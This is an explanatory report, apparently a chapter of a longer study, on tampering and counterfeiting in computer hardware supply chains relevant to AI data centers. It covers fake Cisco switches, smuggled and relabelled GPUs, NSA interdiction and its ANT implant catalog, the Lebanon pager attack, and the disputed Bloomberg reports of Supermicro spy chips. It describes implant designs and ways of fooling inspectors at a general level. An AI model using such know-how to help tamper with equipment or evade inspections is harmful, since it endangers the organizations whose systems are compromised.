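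F-Secure found no back door and had good evidence for that finding. The security processor's software in Counterfeit A matched the genuine switch's, apart from the changes that bypassed signature checks. The counterfeiters had hidden the operating system modification under two layers of obfuscation, and the analysts had to find one of the keys by trial and error. The decoded modification contained only a few changes, which seemed intended only to get around Cisco's licensing protections.

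The evidence is weaker for the second switch, Counterfeit B. Its makers had redesigned the circuit board and replaced the memory chip with an unknown chip whose markings they had burned off with a laser. The data in this chip appeared to be encrypted, so the analysts could not examine it. They found no back door in the rest of the switch's software and concluded with "a reasonable level of confidence" that there was none. The redesign suggests that the counterfeiters either had Cisco's design files or spent heavily on recreating them.

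### When a counterfeit is also a security threat

The extra board in Counterfeit A worked much like a hardware implant, but its purpose was to make a copied switch sellable. The case is good evidence that a small added part can defeat signature checks in equipment a company has bought and deployed. It also fits Harrison and colleagues' conclusion that board attacks usually depend on errors in security design, because Cisco's switch verified its firmware but read it again after the check.

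A fake of this kind makes its owner less safe even without a back door. Janushkevich points out that an intruder who has already broken in over the network would find it easier to stay, because the switch no longer enforces its signature checks properly. Owners who learn that upgrades break their switches may also stop upgrading and miss security fixes.

An intelligence agency could use the counterfeiters' skills and sales channels. It could pay for a few extra lines of code in a fake that already carries altered firmware, without needing anyone at the real manufacturer to cooperate. But as with most seeding, the agency would have little control over where the devices went, and fakes tend to fail, which draws attention to them.

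A buyer who discovers a counterfeit device cannot assume that fraud was the only motive. Andrea Barisani of F-Secure, quoted in Help Net Security's *Investigation highlights the dangers of using counterfeit Cisco switches*, argues that an organization cannot know how serious the modifications are without taking the device apart. F-Secure's investigation took a specialist team, and few companies would pay for one every time they found a suspect switch. Replacing the device and searching the network for signs of an intruder is more realistic.

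### GPUs under false names

A modern data center GPU is very hard to clone, because a counterfeiter would need an advanced foundry and the copy would have to run NVIDIA's software. Sellers have easier ways to cheat, such as passing off a used or repaired GPU as new, or a cheaper model as a better one. A buyer can catch the cheaper model by measuring its memory and speed, but wear on a used GPU is harder to assess.

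Export controls have created a market for repairs as well. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen, China, were repairing advanced NVIDIA GPUs that the United States does not allow into the country. One firm repaired up to 500 a month. Even a legitimate repair changes the board, so a repaired unit may differ from a golden sample, and these differences could help hide a malicious change.

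In another American case, smugglers allegedly disguised genuine GPUs for export. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, from December 2025, alleges that workers in American warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and that export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts. Prosecutors also say that one defendant helped recruit people to inspect the mislabeled GPUs for a logistics company in Hong Kong.

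### The memory shortage of 2026

Shortages make counterfeiting more profitable and push buyers toward unfamiliar sellers. Demand from AI data centers has made memory scarce in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built* reports that memory now makes up 60% of phone maker Fairphone's materials cost, and that smaller laptop and phone makers have to test for fake chips.

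Some of the fakes are crude. *内存造假新套路！使用DDR4颗粒伪装DDR5* (2026), an article on the Chinese gaming site 3DMGame, describes a secondhand module sold as 32 gigabytes of DDR5, the current generation of memory. The buyer took off the heat spreader and found traces of soldering. Someone had ground down older DDR4 chips of the same size, engraved a real DDR5 code on them and soldered them to a DDR5 board. The chips' electrical contacts did not match the board, so the module could hardly have worked. The seller had offered it without any guarantee.

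Other counterfeits are more convincing. The memory brands G.Skill and V-Color said at a Taipei trade show that fake DDR5 was on sale in China, according to the Chinese news report *DDR5假货国内泛滥！马甲、PCB全复刻* (黑白, 2026). V-Color's customers had described copies with apparently identical circuit boards and heat spreaders, but the company had not obtained one, so it could not say which chips were inside.

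These reports concern consumer memory, but a company building a large data center is more likely to buy directly from the makers. An AI server's CPUs use plug-in memory modules, which a dishonest supplier or repairer could replace with fakes. Counterfeiters have much less chance of replacing the memory inside a GPU's package. A fake module mainly threatens the server's reliability.

### Data center cargo theft

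Verisk's *Cargo Theft Holds Steady in Q3* (2025) found that criminals were also targeting shipments of servers in the third quarter of 2025. These shipments were often worth millions of dollars but traveled as ordinary dry goods. Cargo theft overall then became less frequent but more costly. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) counts 677 thefts in the second quarter of 2026, averaging about $450,000 each. Losses totaled $304 million, up from $135.7 million in the same quarter of 2025.

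Only part of that total is computer hardware. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Overhaul that electronics made up 22% of cargo thefts in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* relays an NBC report that thieves stole more than $100 million of computing and related equipment between June and late October 2026. One theft in Reno, Nevada, that year took $38 million of equipment. The gangs break into companies' accounts, ram trucks and send false GPS signals.

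Thieves want to resell what they steal, and none of these reports alleges that they altered it. But stolen servers can reach the gray market with their original labels after weeks in unknown hands. Someone who wanted to alter a shipment and return it could use the same methods. A GPS record doesn't prove that a truck stayed on its route, because gangs can fake the signal.

### The Supermicro smuggling case

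In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China without export licenses. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The charges concern export controls, smuggling and fraud, although some websites describe the case as hardware tampering. The charges are also unrelated to Bloomberg's reports about spy chips on Supermicro motherboards.

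The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, claiming to be their final user. The servers generally went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

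The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummies", or non-working replicas. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment says that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. It also describes false leases that made the customer appear to have enough data center space for all its purchases.

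Some of the same dummies appeared again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department in December 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. They then packed the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it succeeded.

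Some of the defendants' cases are still unresolved. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro cut ties with all three and says it is not a defendant.

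As the hair dryer shows, a serial number sticker proves little, because a genuine sticker with a valid number passes any check against the manufacturer's records, whatever machine it is on. An inspector who switched on a few servers chosen at random would have found the dummies immediately, but would not have detected a working machine with another machine's sticker. To detect that, the inspector would need to compare the sticker with an identity stored in the hardware, preferably one protected by cryptography.

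### Countermeasures and their gaps

Buying from the maker or an authorized distributor is the simplest defense against counterfeits. It shortens the chain of people who handle the goods and gives the buyer someone to hold responsible. But it depends on the maker's own staff being honest, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that people inside the manufacturer helped get false orders approved. Authorized distributors can also run out of stock, as in the memory shortage, and they don't sell discontinued parts.

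Manufacturers also try to make their products harder to imitate. Cisco's *Identify Counterfeit and Pirated Products* describes security labels on the company's cartons and holograms on most of its circuit boards and transceivers. These help if the buyer checks them. Both counterfeits that F-Secure examined lacked the holograms, but the buyer would have had to open the case to notice.

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes two standards on counterfeit electronic parts. AS5553, first issued in 2009, covers how equipment makers buy parts, vet suppliers, keep suspect parts off the market and report them. AS6171, from 2016, specifies laboratory tests. The lab inspects the part's surface, wipes it with solvents that can remove a false coating, X-rays the part, analyzes its materials and measures its electrical behavior. It may also dissolve the package to read the maker's marks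 on the silicon.

These tests suit cheap chips that arrive by the thousand, because a lab can destroy a few samples and judge the batch by them. They are poorly suited to checking eight expensive GPUs, and sampling can miss fakes in a mixed batch. AS6171 also applies to individual parts, so its tests would not by themselves reveal an extra board wired underneath a finished switch.

Congress tightened the rules for defense contractors in December 2011, after the Senate committee's hearings. Since 2014 the Pentagon has required its larger contractors to run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits. In most cases, they must pay to replace any that get through. Under a 2016 rule, contractors must buy from the manufacturer or authorized suppliers where possible, and take responsibility for a part's authenticity when they buy elsewhere. These rules don't apply to a private AI company unless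 it supplies the military. They also didn't stop Aksoy, who still had a warehouse full of counterfeits in 2021.

These measures are designed to catch parts with a false identity or history. A genuine chip with a trojan added at the factory would pass them, because an authorized distributor would deliver it with correct papers, its markings would survive the solvent, and a lab that opened it would find the right maker's name on the silicon.

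## Interception of equipment in transit by intelligence agencies, from 2007

Ordering from the manufacturer avoids most counterfeits, but someone may still open the box on its way to the data center. The US National Security Agency (NSA) opened shipments of equipment bound for its foreign targets. Most of the evidence comes from the agency's documents, many of which former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

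The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* reviews what documents from 2007 to 2013 show about supply chains. A 2007 presentation on Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit, describes changing a target's software and firmware over a network "or by physical interdiction". It credits the two methods, taken together, with some of American intelligence's most significant successes. According to another presentation from that year, the NSA used supply-chain operations against "isolated or complex networks".

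### The June 2010 newsletter

The most detailed description is an article in an internal newsletter, the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). The journalist Glenn Greenwald published part of it in 2014, and *Der Spiegel* published a fuller version the next year. An operation went as follows:

1. With help from other American intelligence agencies, the NSA intercepted a shipment of servers, routers or other network equipment on its way to a target.
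2. It diverted the shipment to a secret location, where TAO staff carefully opened the packages.
3. They installed a "beacon", an implant that contacts the NSA once the device is running.
4. They repackaged the device and sent it on to its original destination.
5. After the customer had installed the device, the beacon called back to hidden NSA servers. Operators used this connection to take further control of the device and explore the network around it.

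In one example from the article, the NSA altered equipment that the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment had ordered for its internet backbone. Several months later, a beacon in the equipment contacted the NSA, and the agency discovered that the country's mobile phone network used the same backbone. It could then automatically collect records showing who called whom and where the callers were. The records helped it get into other mobile networks in the region, including a switch that gave it access to the content of calls.

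The author was telling colleagues about a success, so the article does not report how many beacons never called back or how often customers noticed something wrong. It also does not explain what the beacons were. *Der Spiegel* reported that agents at these "load stations" either loaded malware or installed hardware (quoted in MacDailyNews, 2013). The Syrian case is therefore strong evidence that the NSA opened and altered equipment in transit, but not that it added a physical part.

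A slide from 2013 describes another operation, against a target that had ordered equipment from a manufacturer in China for a network that carried classified phone calls. The NSA intercepted the order at an "overseas location" and added beacons. According to the slide, analysts had worked out in detail how the target bought its hardware, which left the agency well placed to do the same again.

Some of this work may have taken place close to the factories. The Intercept also published a 2012 guide to an NSA program called TAREX, whose staff carried out clandestine operations in the field, including "supply chain-enabling" and "hardware implant-enabling" work. TAREX had staff in Beijing, South Korea and Germany, though the guide does not describe their work there.

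Interdiction accounted for only a small part of the NSA's hacking. *Der Spiegel* reported that American intelligence planned to have infiltrated about 85,000 computers worldwide by the end of 2013, and that TAO did most of this over the internet. Remote attacks are cheaper and do not require locating a shipment.

### The ANT catalog

In December 2013, *Der Spiegel* published 49 pages of a catalog of spying tools available to TAO. The pages date from 2008 and 2009. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. It was probably not Snowden, because the journalist James Bamford searched Snowden's documents and found no mention of the catalog.

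One entry in the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) is IRONCHEF, designed for the HP ProLiant DL380 G5, a server of that period. It combines three things:

- A hardware implant with a two-way radio. It connects to the server's I2C bus, a simple two-wire link that computers use for small components such as temperature sensors.
- An altered BIOS. It uses System Management Mode, a special state of the processor that the operating system cannot see into, to communicate with the implant.
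- Ordinary spying software, which runs on the server.

According to the catalog, the NSA installs all three "through interdiction". If the customer later removes the spying software, an operator at a listening post contacts the implant by radio, finds out why the software disappeared, and reinstalls it.

An agency might add hardware because IRONCHEF would survive a disk wipe and its radio would keep working if the server were disconnected from the internet. But the listening post has to be close enough to pick up a transmitter inside a metal case. The implant can affect the server only through the altered BIOS, so a customer who restored a clean BIOS would probably disable the implant without finding it.

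Many other entries involve no hardware at all. The table lists some of those aimed at servers and network equipment.

| Entry | Target | What the NSA adds | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRONCHEF | HP ProLiant servers | Hardware, altered BIOS and software | Interdiction |
| GODSURGE | Dell PowerEdge servers | Hardware on a debugging port, and software | Interdiction |
| FIREWALK | Wired networks | Hardware hidden in a network socket | Not stated |
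| COTTONMOUTH-I | Computers with USB ports | Hardware hidden in a USB plug | Not stated |
| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell PowerEdge servers | Firmware only | Remote access or interdiction |
| IRATEMONK | Hard drives from four makers | Firmware only | Remote access or interdiction |
| JETPLOW | Cisco firewalls | Firmware only | Remotely, if other NSA software is already there |
| HALLUXWATER | Huawei firewalls | Firmware only | Not stated |
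| HEADWATER | Huawei routers | Firmware only | Over the internet |

A product's presence in the catalog is not evidence that the NSA intercepted it. The agency could install HEADWATER on a router remotely. With physical access to a machine, an operator with no technical skills could install DEITYBOUNCE using only a USB stick.

Fifty FIREWALK units, which could copy traffic from a network and inject new traffic by radio, cost $537,000, or $10,740 each. Fifty COTTONMOUTH-I plugs cost just over $1 million. At these prices, an agency would reserve the devices for chosen targets. The Register (2013) reported that GODSURGE used common off-the-shelf components that nobody could trace directly to the NSA. A customer who found a GODSURGE implant might therefore not learn who had put it there.

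The catalog is better evidence of the NSA's capabilities than of its operations. It lists JETPLOW as "widely deployed" and HALLUXWATER as deployed, but IRONCHEF only as ready for immediate delivery.

### Germany, France, China and Russia

The Snowden documents also contain claims about other countries, several of them from Intellipedia, an internal wiki for American intelligence agencies. According to one page, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had set up a few front companies by 2005 to get access to computer components through the supply chain. The Americans learned this in an official exchange with a partner service. The page does not name the target or describe what the companies did.

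According to the same page, France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything that passed through them. The claim comes from one cooperative source with indirect access. If it is true, the DGSE did not need to intercept the equipment in transit because it had supplied it.

The material on China and Russia mostly concerns capability. A 2009 National Intelligence Estimate on cyber threats, which gives the collective judgment of all American intelligence agencies, concluded that Russia was able to carry out supply-chain operations and that China was "probably" carrying them out. The agencies had high confidence that globalization had increased the potential for hidden tampering, but only moderate confidence that such tampering would happen partly through altered manufacturing and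 insiders.

The estimate acknowledged that victims were unwilling to report incidents, that the agencies lacked the technology to detect tampering reliably, and that "considerable uncertainty" affected the whole assessment. The small number of known Chinese cases was therefore weak evidence that China rarely tampered with equipment. The estimate also does not prove that China installed implants, since it was based on little direct evidence of any.

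An Intellipedia page from 2012 refers to malicious BIOS code from the Chinese military and a Russian hacking group. It also lists BIOS versions from AMI and Award, two major suppliers, as "currently compromised". The Intercept points out that this could mean either that China had altered them or merely that they contained known flaws. In either case, the page concerns firmware rather than added parts.

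### Cisco's protest and decoy addresses

The photographs in the 2010 newsletter hurt Cisco's foreign sales because they showed NSA staff opening a Cisco box. In May 2014 Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Barack Obama that "we simply cannot operate this way" and asked for new "standards of conduct", according to iTnews' *Cisco's Chambers urges Obama to curb NSA surveillance*. At a conference soon afterwards, he called for countries to agree not to interfere with the supply chain, Network Computing reported.

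Cisco also shipped equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected to them, its security chief, John Stewart, said in March 2015. An agency that did not know which router was going to its target would "have to target all of them", he said in The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015). Some customers drove to a distributor to collect their equipment.

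Decoy addresses should help against an agency that picks out boxes by their labels. They are much less useful if the agency can read the customer's email or the seller's order records, and the 2013 slide suggests that the NSA studied its targets' purchasing in this kind of detail. Decoys are also harder to use for AI equipment than for a router, because a rack with 72 GPUs is conspicuous and only a limited number of buildings have enough power to run it.

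Collecting the equipment removes the carrier from the chain but does not protect against tampering before the equipment reaches the distributor. CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* (2015) reports Stewart's view that Cisco loses control of a device after handing it to DHL or FedEx, though he thought the risk was low for most customers.

### The missing specimens

Reporters asked Stewart whether Cisco had ever found strange hardware in its products. He replied that it could not have, because only the NSA would know for sure. The Register adds that Cisco had searched its routers and found nothing, and did not know what an NSA device would look like.

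Outside researchers appear to have published no teardown of a server or router that the NSA altered in transit. The evidence for some of the firmware attacks is stronger. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported malicious hard drive firmware, similar to IRATEMONK, from a group it called Equation. The following year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published working attack software, some of it under code names from the catalog. These finds make it very likely that the catalog is genuine, but they include none of the hardware it lists.

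Trammell Hudson, a security researcher who has found serious flaws in Apple's startup firmware, gave The Intercept two possible explanations for the shortage of examples: the industry is bad at detecting such attacks, or agencies use them only in very narrowly targeted operations. Both are probably true. The catalog's prices suggest narrow targeting, and few customers would take apart a working router to look for a part they could not recognize. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, said that only destructive testing against a golden sample (a unit known to be untampered) could clear a server, and that defining such a sample was "difficult to impossible".

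The documents are also old. IRONCHEF was made for a server that is now obsolete, and both AMI and the company behind Award say that BIOS security has improved greatly since then. Better signature checks would make many of the catalog's firmware changes harder to install. They would be less effective against hardware such as FIREWALK, which taps network traffic directly, although encryption would limit what it could read. The NSA has not disclosed whether it still intercepts equipment, but in two more recent cases, governments tampered with goods on their way to a buyer.

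### Exploding pagers in Lebanon, 2024

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in areas of Lebanon where the armed group Hezbollah was strong. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (Sarker, Das and colleagues, 2025) puts the toll at 42 dead and more than 3,500 injured. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged approving the pager attack.

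Early that year, Hezbollah's leaders had told members to replace their smartphones with pagers because they thought simpler devices were safer from surveillance. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo. BAC Consulting, a Hungarian company licensed to use the brand, served as a cover for supplying the altered devices, and shell companies helped hide their origin. The most widely discussed explanation is that the battery packs contained the explosive PETN. Overheating batteries alone would have been less powerful and harder to control.

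Sarker and colleagues suggest in one place that Israeli operatives intercepted the pagers during distribution, and in another that the license allowed the attackers to make or distribute the pagers themselves. An attacker who runs the supplier does not need to divert or reseal shipments, and can choose who gets the altered goods, which is difficult with ordinary seeding. But running a supplier takes a lot of preparation. In the timeline for the walkie-talkies, the attackers acquired discontinued radios in 2014, set up shell companies in 2015 and began altering the devices in 2016.

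Decoy addresses and tamper-proof seals do not help a customer whose supplier is the attacker. Checking that the seller has the manufacturer's permission might not help either, since BAC had a license. A front company would struggle to become a supplier of complete GPU servers, but it could more plausibly sell cables, transceivers or replacement power supplies to a data center. The attacks prove that a state can get thousands of altered devices to a wary customer, but they do not show whether the same method would work for spying, which requires a device to keep working unnoticed and to send data out.

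### Trackers in AI servers, 2025

In August 2025, Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* cited two people with direct knowledge who said that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips. The aim was to catch smugglers breaking export controls. Five people in the server supply chain also said they knew of trackers in shipments of AI servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro.

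The trackers were usually in the packaging. But in a 2024 case that two of these people described, a shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and others inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro machines. Some of the trackers were about the size of a smartphone.

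A device that reports only its location is not a hardware implant, because it gives no one access to the server's data. But whoever put trackers inside those servers could also have added an implant. Reuters' sources did not know who installed the trackers or at what point on the route. The manufacturer may have known, because the authorities sometimes get a company's consent, though they can also act without telling it. Dell said it was not aware of any such government program, and Supermicro declined to comment.

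The practice dates back to at least 1985, when American customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and installed a tracker. Law enforcement agencies can use a tracker as evidence in court, so, unlike an NSA beacon, it may eventually become public.

Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted AI servers for trackers. In an American criminal case, prosecutors quoted a message telling a defendant to search servers containing NVIDIA H200 chips "carefully" for a tracker. These searches show that people who handle AI servers can find some added devices by opening the case. Nobody knows how many they miss, and a tracker the size of a phone is far easier to spot than a part soldered among hundreds of others.

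Hidden trackers have not stopped the smuggling of AI chips into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into the country in 2024 and 2025. American policymakers are increasingly interested in location verification, which would let regulators check where a chip is without a hidden tracker. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over fears that its chips contained back doors, which the company denied.

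## The Supermicro implant reports of 2018 and 2021

The best-known accusation of hardware tampering against China is that its spies added chips at the factory to server motherboards from Supermicro, a server maker in San Jose, California. The NSA documents describe agents altering equipment later, on its way to chosen targets. *Bloomberg Businessweek* made the accusation against China in October 2018, and Bloomberg published a longer article in February 2021. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon say the story is false.

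Supermicro designs most of its products itself but pays other companies to make them. The hardware security firm River Loop Security (2018) found from public filings that a Taiwanese company, Ablecom, coordinated the contract manufacturers and stored the finished parts. The brother of Supermicro's chief executive ran Ablecom. An attacker who wanted to alter a Supermicro board could therefore have worked through any of several companies besides Supermicro.

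### What Bloomberg reported in October 2018

The first article, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, described a chip about the size of a grain of rice. The chip looked like a signal conditioning coupler, a small and ordinary component, according to Meyer's (2018) summary in *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*. It allegedly changed the server's operating system so that spies could contact and control the machine remotely. According to a passage quoted by HSToday, two officials told Bloomberg that operatives from a unit of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, had inserted the chips during manufacturing. Bloomberg reported that this happened at factories run by Chinese subcontractors.

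The article named two companies that had supposedly found the chips:

- **Amazon.** In 2015 Amazon was preparing to buy Elemental, a video-compression company whose servers used Supermicro boards. Security testers found the chips while checking Elemental's systems, and American investigators opened a secret inquiry that was still running three years later. Amazon also found altered boards in its Chinese data centers.
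- **Apple.** Company insiders said that Apple found malicious chips on Supermicro boards in the same year.

Bloomberg reported that the chips had reached almost 30 companies, including a major bank and government contractors. It also reported that American intelligence had warned the White House in 2014 that China's military planned to put chips on Supermicro boards. The FBI issued no public warning, partly because the boards were used by so many organizations and nobody knew which of them was the target.

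Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources, including six current and former national security officials, three Apple insiders and two people at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story* (Fleishman, 2018) quotes a statement in which Bloomberg said that it had conducted more than 100 interviews and that the 17 sources had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". This wording leaves unclear how many of them confirmed the chip itself and whether any had seen one.

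Supermicro's shares fell 41% that day, according to *Stock in Server Company Super Micro Cratered After Report Alleging Chinese Hacking* (Vanian, 2018). The trade publication DCD reported that the company later moved production out of China because customers were worried.

### The telecom company

On October 9 Bloomberg published a second allegation, this time from a named source. Yossi Appleboum, joint chief executive of the security company Sepio Systems, said he had found an implant in a Supermicro server at a large American telecom company that August. His company was surveying the data center when experts noticed unusual communications from the server. They inspected it and found that someone had altered its Ethernet connector, the socket for the network cable. A confidentiality agreement prevented Appleboum from naming the telecom company.

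Hiding an implant in ethernet hardware is technically reasonable, since the NSA's catalog includes FIREWALK, an implant hidden in a network socket. But Axios' *Bloomberg: China bugged ethernet hardware, too* (2018) noted that the account came from one person and that outsiders could hardly verify it without knowing the customer. Even if true, the account would not confirm the rice-sized chip or the reported discoveries at Apple and Amazon, because it involved a different device in another part of the server. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, thought the attack would make more sense in firmware.

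### What each denial covered

Apple (2018) denied almost everything Bloomberg had reported about it. It said that it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was under no gag order. Bloomberg had linked about 7,000 Supermicro servers to Topsy, a company Apple had bought, but Apple said the number was about 2,000.

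Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident, in which Apple found an infected driver (software that operates a hardware component) on one Supermicro server in a lab. Apple concluded that the infection was accidental.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company had searched its emails and its data center, financial and shipping records, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story*. He called on Bloomberg to retract the article, apparently the first time Apple had publicly asked a news organization for a retraction. A senior engineer who took part in Apple's internal investigation told BuzzFeed News, in an interview quoted by Gizmodo, that nobody had given the team a chip or a board to examine.

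Amazon's denial was just as specific. AWS's security chief, Steve Schmidt, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, which identified no problems with modified hardware. He also denied that Amazon had found altered boards in Beijing or taken part in a government investigation. Bloomberg had suggested that Amazon sold its Chinese data center equipment to a local partner to get rid of the Supermicro servers. Schmidt replied that new Chinese regulations had required the transfer.

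Amazon's blog post denied finding modified hardware in "any Elemental or Amazon systems". The company's earlier emailed statement was narrower, and emptywheel's *Rattled* asked whether its wording still allowed for bad firmware, or for an investigation by an agency other than the FBI.

These denials are strong evidence against the claims about Apple and Amazon. Both companies could have declined to comment, but they made detailed statements that a single leaked email could have disproved, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress. Pixel Envy's *Supermicrofragilisticexpialidocious*, a blog post on the two Bloomberg articles, argues that false statements of this kind would have exposed the companies to severe penalties.

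Supermicro's denial is weaker evidence, even if it is honest. The company said it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer or government agency had ever told it about one. But investigators who suspected spies among a company's staff or suppliers would have good reason not to tell the company.

The first government statements were cautious. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) each said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies. According to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*, the NCSC also asked anyone with credible intelligence about the reports to come forward. This request suggests that the NCSC did not already know the story to be true, but a British agency might not have known about a secret American investigation.

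Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen soon said her department had no evidence to support the article, and Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats said he had no evidence of tampering with Supermicro products. FBI Director Christopher Wray told senators to "be careful what you read" but did not explicitly deny that the FBI was investigating. The NSA said it was "befuddled". Nielsen and Wray also told the Senate that the general threat of supply-chain tampering was real.

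### The test Supermicro commissioned

In December 2018, Supermicro told customers that an outside firm it had hired to examine its boards had found no malicious hardware (Supermicro, 2018). The sample included the type of board pictured in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies named in it, and newer boards. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, cites a person familiar with the work who identified the firm as Nardello & Co, an investigations company. This person said that Nardello also checked software and design files and looked for unauthorized signals leaving the boards.

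The result is useful evidence against a chip on every board of a certain model, because inspecting even one such board would have revealed it. It is much weaker evidence against an attack on a few customers. If a fraction *p* of boards are altered and an inspector picks *n* at random, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With one altered board in 100, a sample of 100 would miss the tampering 37% of the time. With one in 10,000, the same sample would miss it 99% of the time. Supermicro's letter did not give the sample size.

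The boards may not have come from Apple's or Amazon's data centers. Menn's source described them as versions that Supermicro had sold to the two companies, which could mean only that they were the same model. Supermicro also paid for the work, though customers could ask for more detail about the findings.

River Loop Security separately reviewed Supermicro boards and also found no suspicious chips. Its engineers took the devices apart, traced the connections between components and X-rayed some of the boards. They also compared the firmware in the memory chips with Supermicro's published copies. Without a circuit diagram from Supermicro, they had to work out what each connection was for. They warned that even a perfect check of one board provides no assurance about the next ten thousand boards.

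Supermicro argued that its normal production checks would have caught any tampering. It posts its own employees at assembly contractors, tests each layer of a board, and repeatedly compares boards with the design. These checks should catch a part added by a dishonest worker on the production line. They might miss a change made in the design files, since the altered boards would match the altered design.

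### The February 2021 article

Robertson and Riley returned to the subject on February 12, 2021, after speaking to more than 50 people. They now described a Chinese campaign lasting about a decade, with three main episodes:

1. In 2010 the Pentagon found thousands of its servers sending military network data to China. The cause was code hidden in the chips that start the machines.
2. In 2014 Intel discovered that a Chinese hacking group had entered its network through a single server, which had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
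3. In 2015 the FBI warned several companies that Chinese operatives had hidden an extra chip, loaded with backdoor code, in one manufacturer's servers.

Bloomberg named Supermicro as the supplier in all three cases. According to the article, American officials kept the discoveries largely secret to learn more about China's methods. They kept Supermicro servers away from classified networks but often left them running elsewhere to avoid alerting the attackers.

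The 2021 report had better sources than the 2018 one. Fourteen former law enforcement and intelligence officials said the government had been investigating for years. Five of them said that, starting in about 2012, the FBI had used warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to monitor the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers. A court approves such warrants only if the government shows probable cause that the target is working for a foreign power, so if the officials were right, a judge had found good reason to suspect these workers.

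Executives from ten companies and a large city utility said that they had received official warnings about the added chips. Several people also gave accounts under their own names, including:

- Mike Janke, a venture capitalist, said that the FBI had briefed two security companies he advises in early 2018. The companies then examined altered Supermicro boards and confirmed that they contained malicious chips.
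- Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, said that US Air Force officials had told him about chips built into the layers of the board. The attackers had known the design well enough to get the boards through quality tests.
- Darren Mott, a retired FBI counterintelligence supervisor, said that a colleague had described a small additional component to him in October 2018.

Janke's account is the most important because it describes an examination of altered boards months before the first article appeared. But the account is secondhand, and he said the companies could not speak publicly.

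The article also cited sworn testimony about Lenovo. Lee Chieffalo, who had managed a Marine network center in Iraq, told a court in 2010 that Lenovo laptops sold to the American military contained a chip that recorded data and sent it to China. Three former officials supported his account. The account makes the general accusation somewhat more plausible, but it is not evidence about Supermicro's boards.

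### Added chips, altered firmware and an infected download

Only some of these allegations involve a hardware implant. The others involve malicious firmware or ordinary malware on unaltered hardware.

| Alleged episode | What the attackers altered | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2010 | Startup firmware | Former officials |
| Intel, 2014 | A file on Supermicro's update site | Accounts of an internal Intel presentation |
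| Amazon and Apple, 2015 | Motherboards, by adding a chip | Anonymous officials and company insiders |
| FBI and Air Force warnings | Motherboards, by adding a chip | People who received warnings or heard about them, including Janke, Quinn and Mott |
| Telecom company, 2018 | An Ethernet connector | Appleboum |

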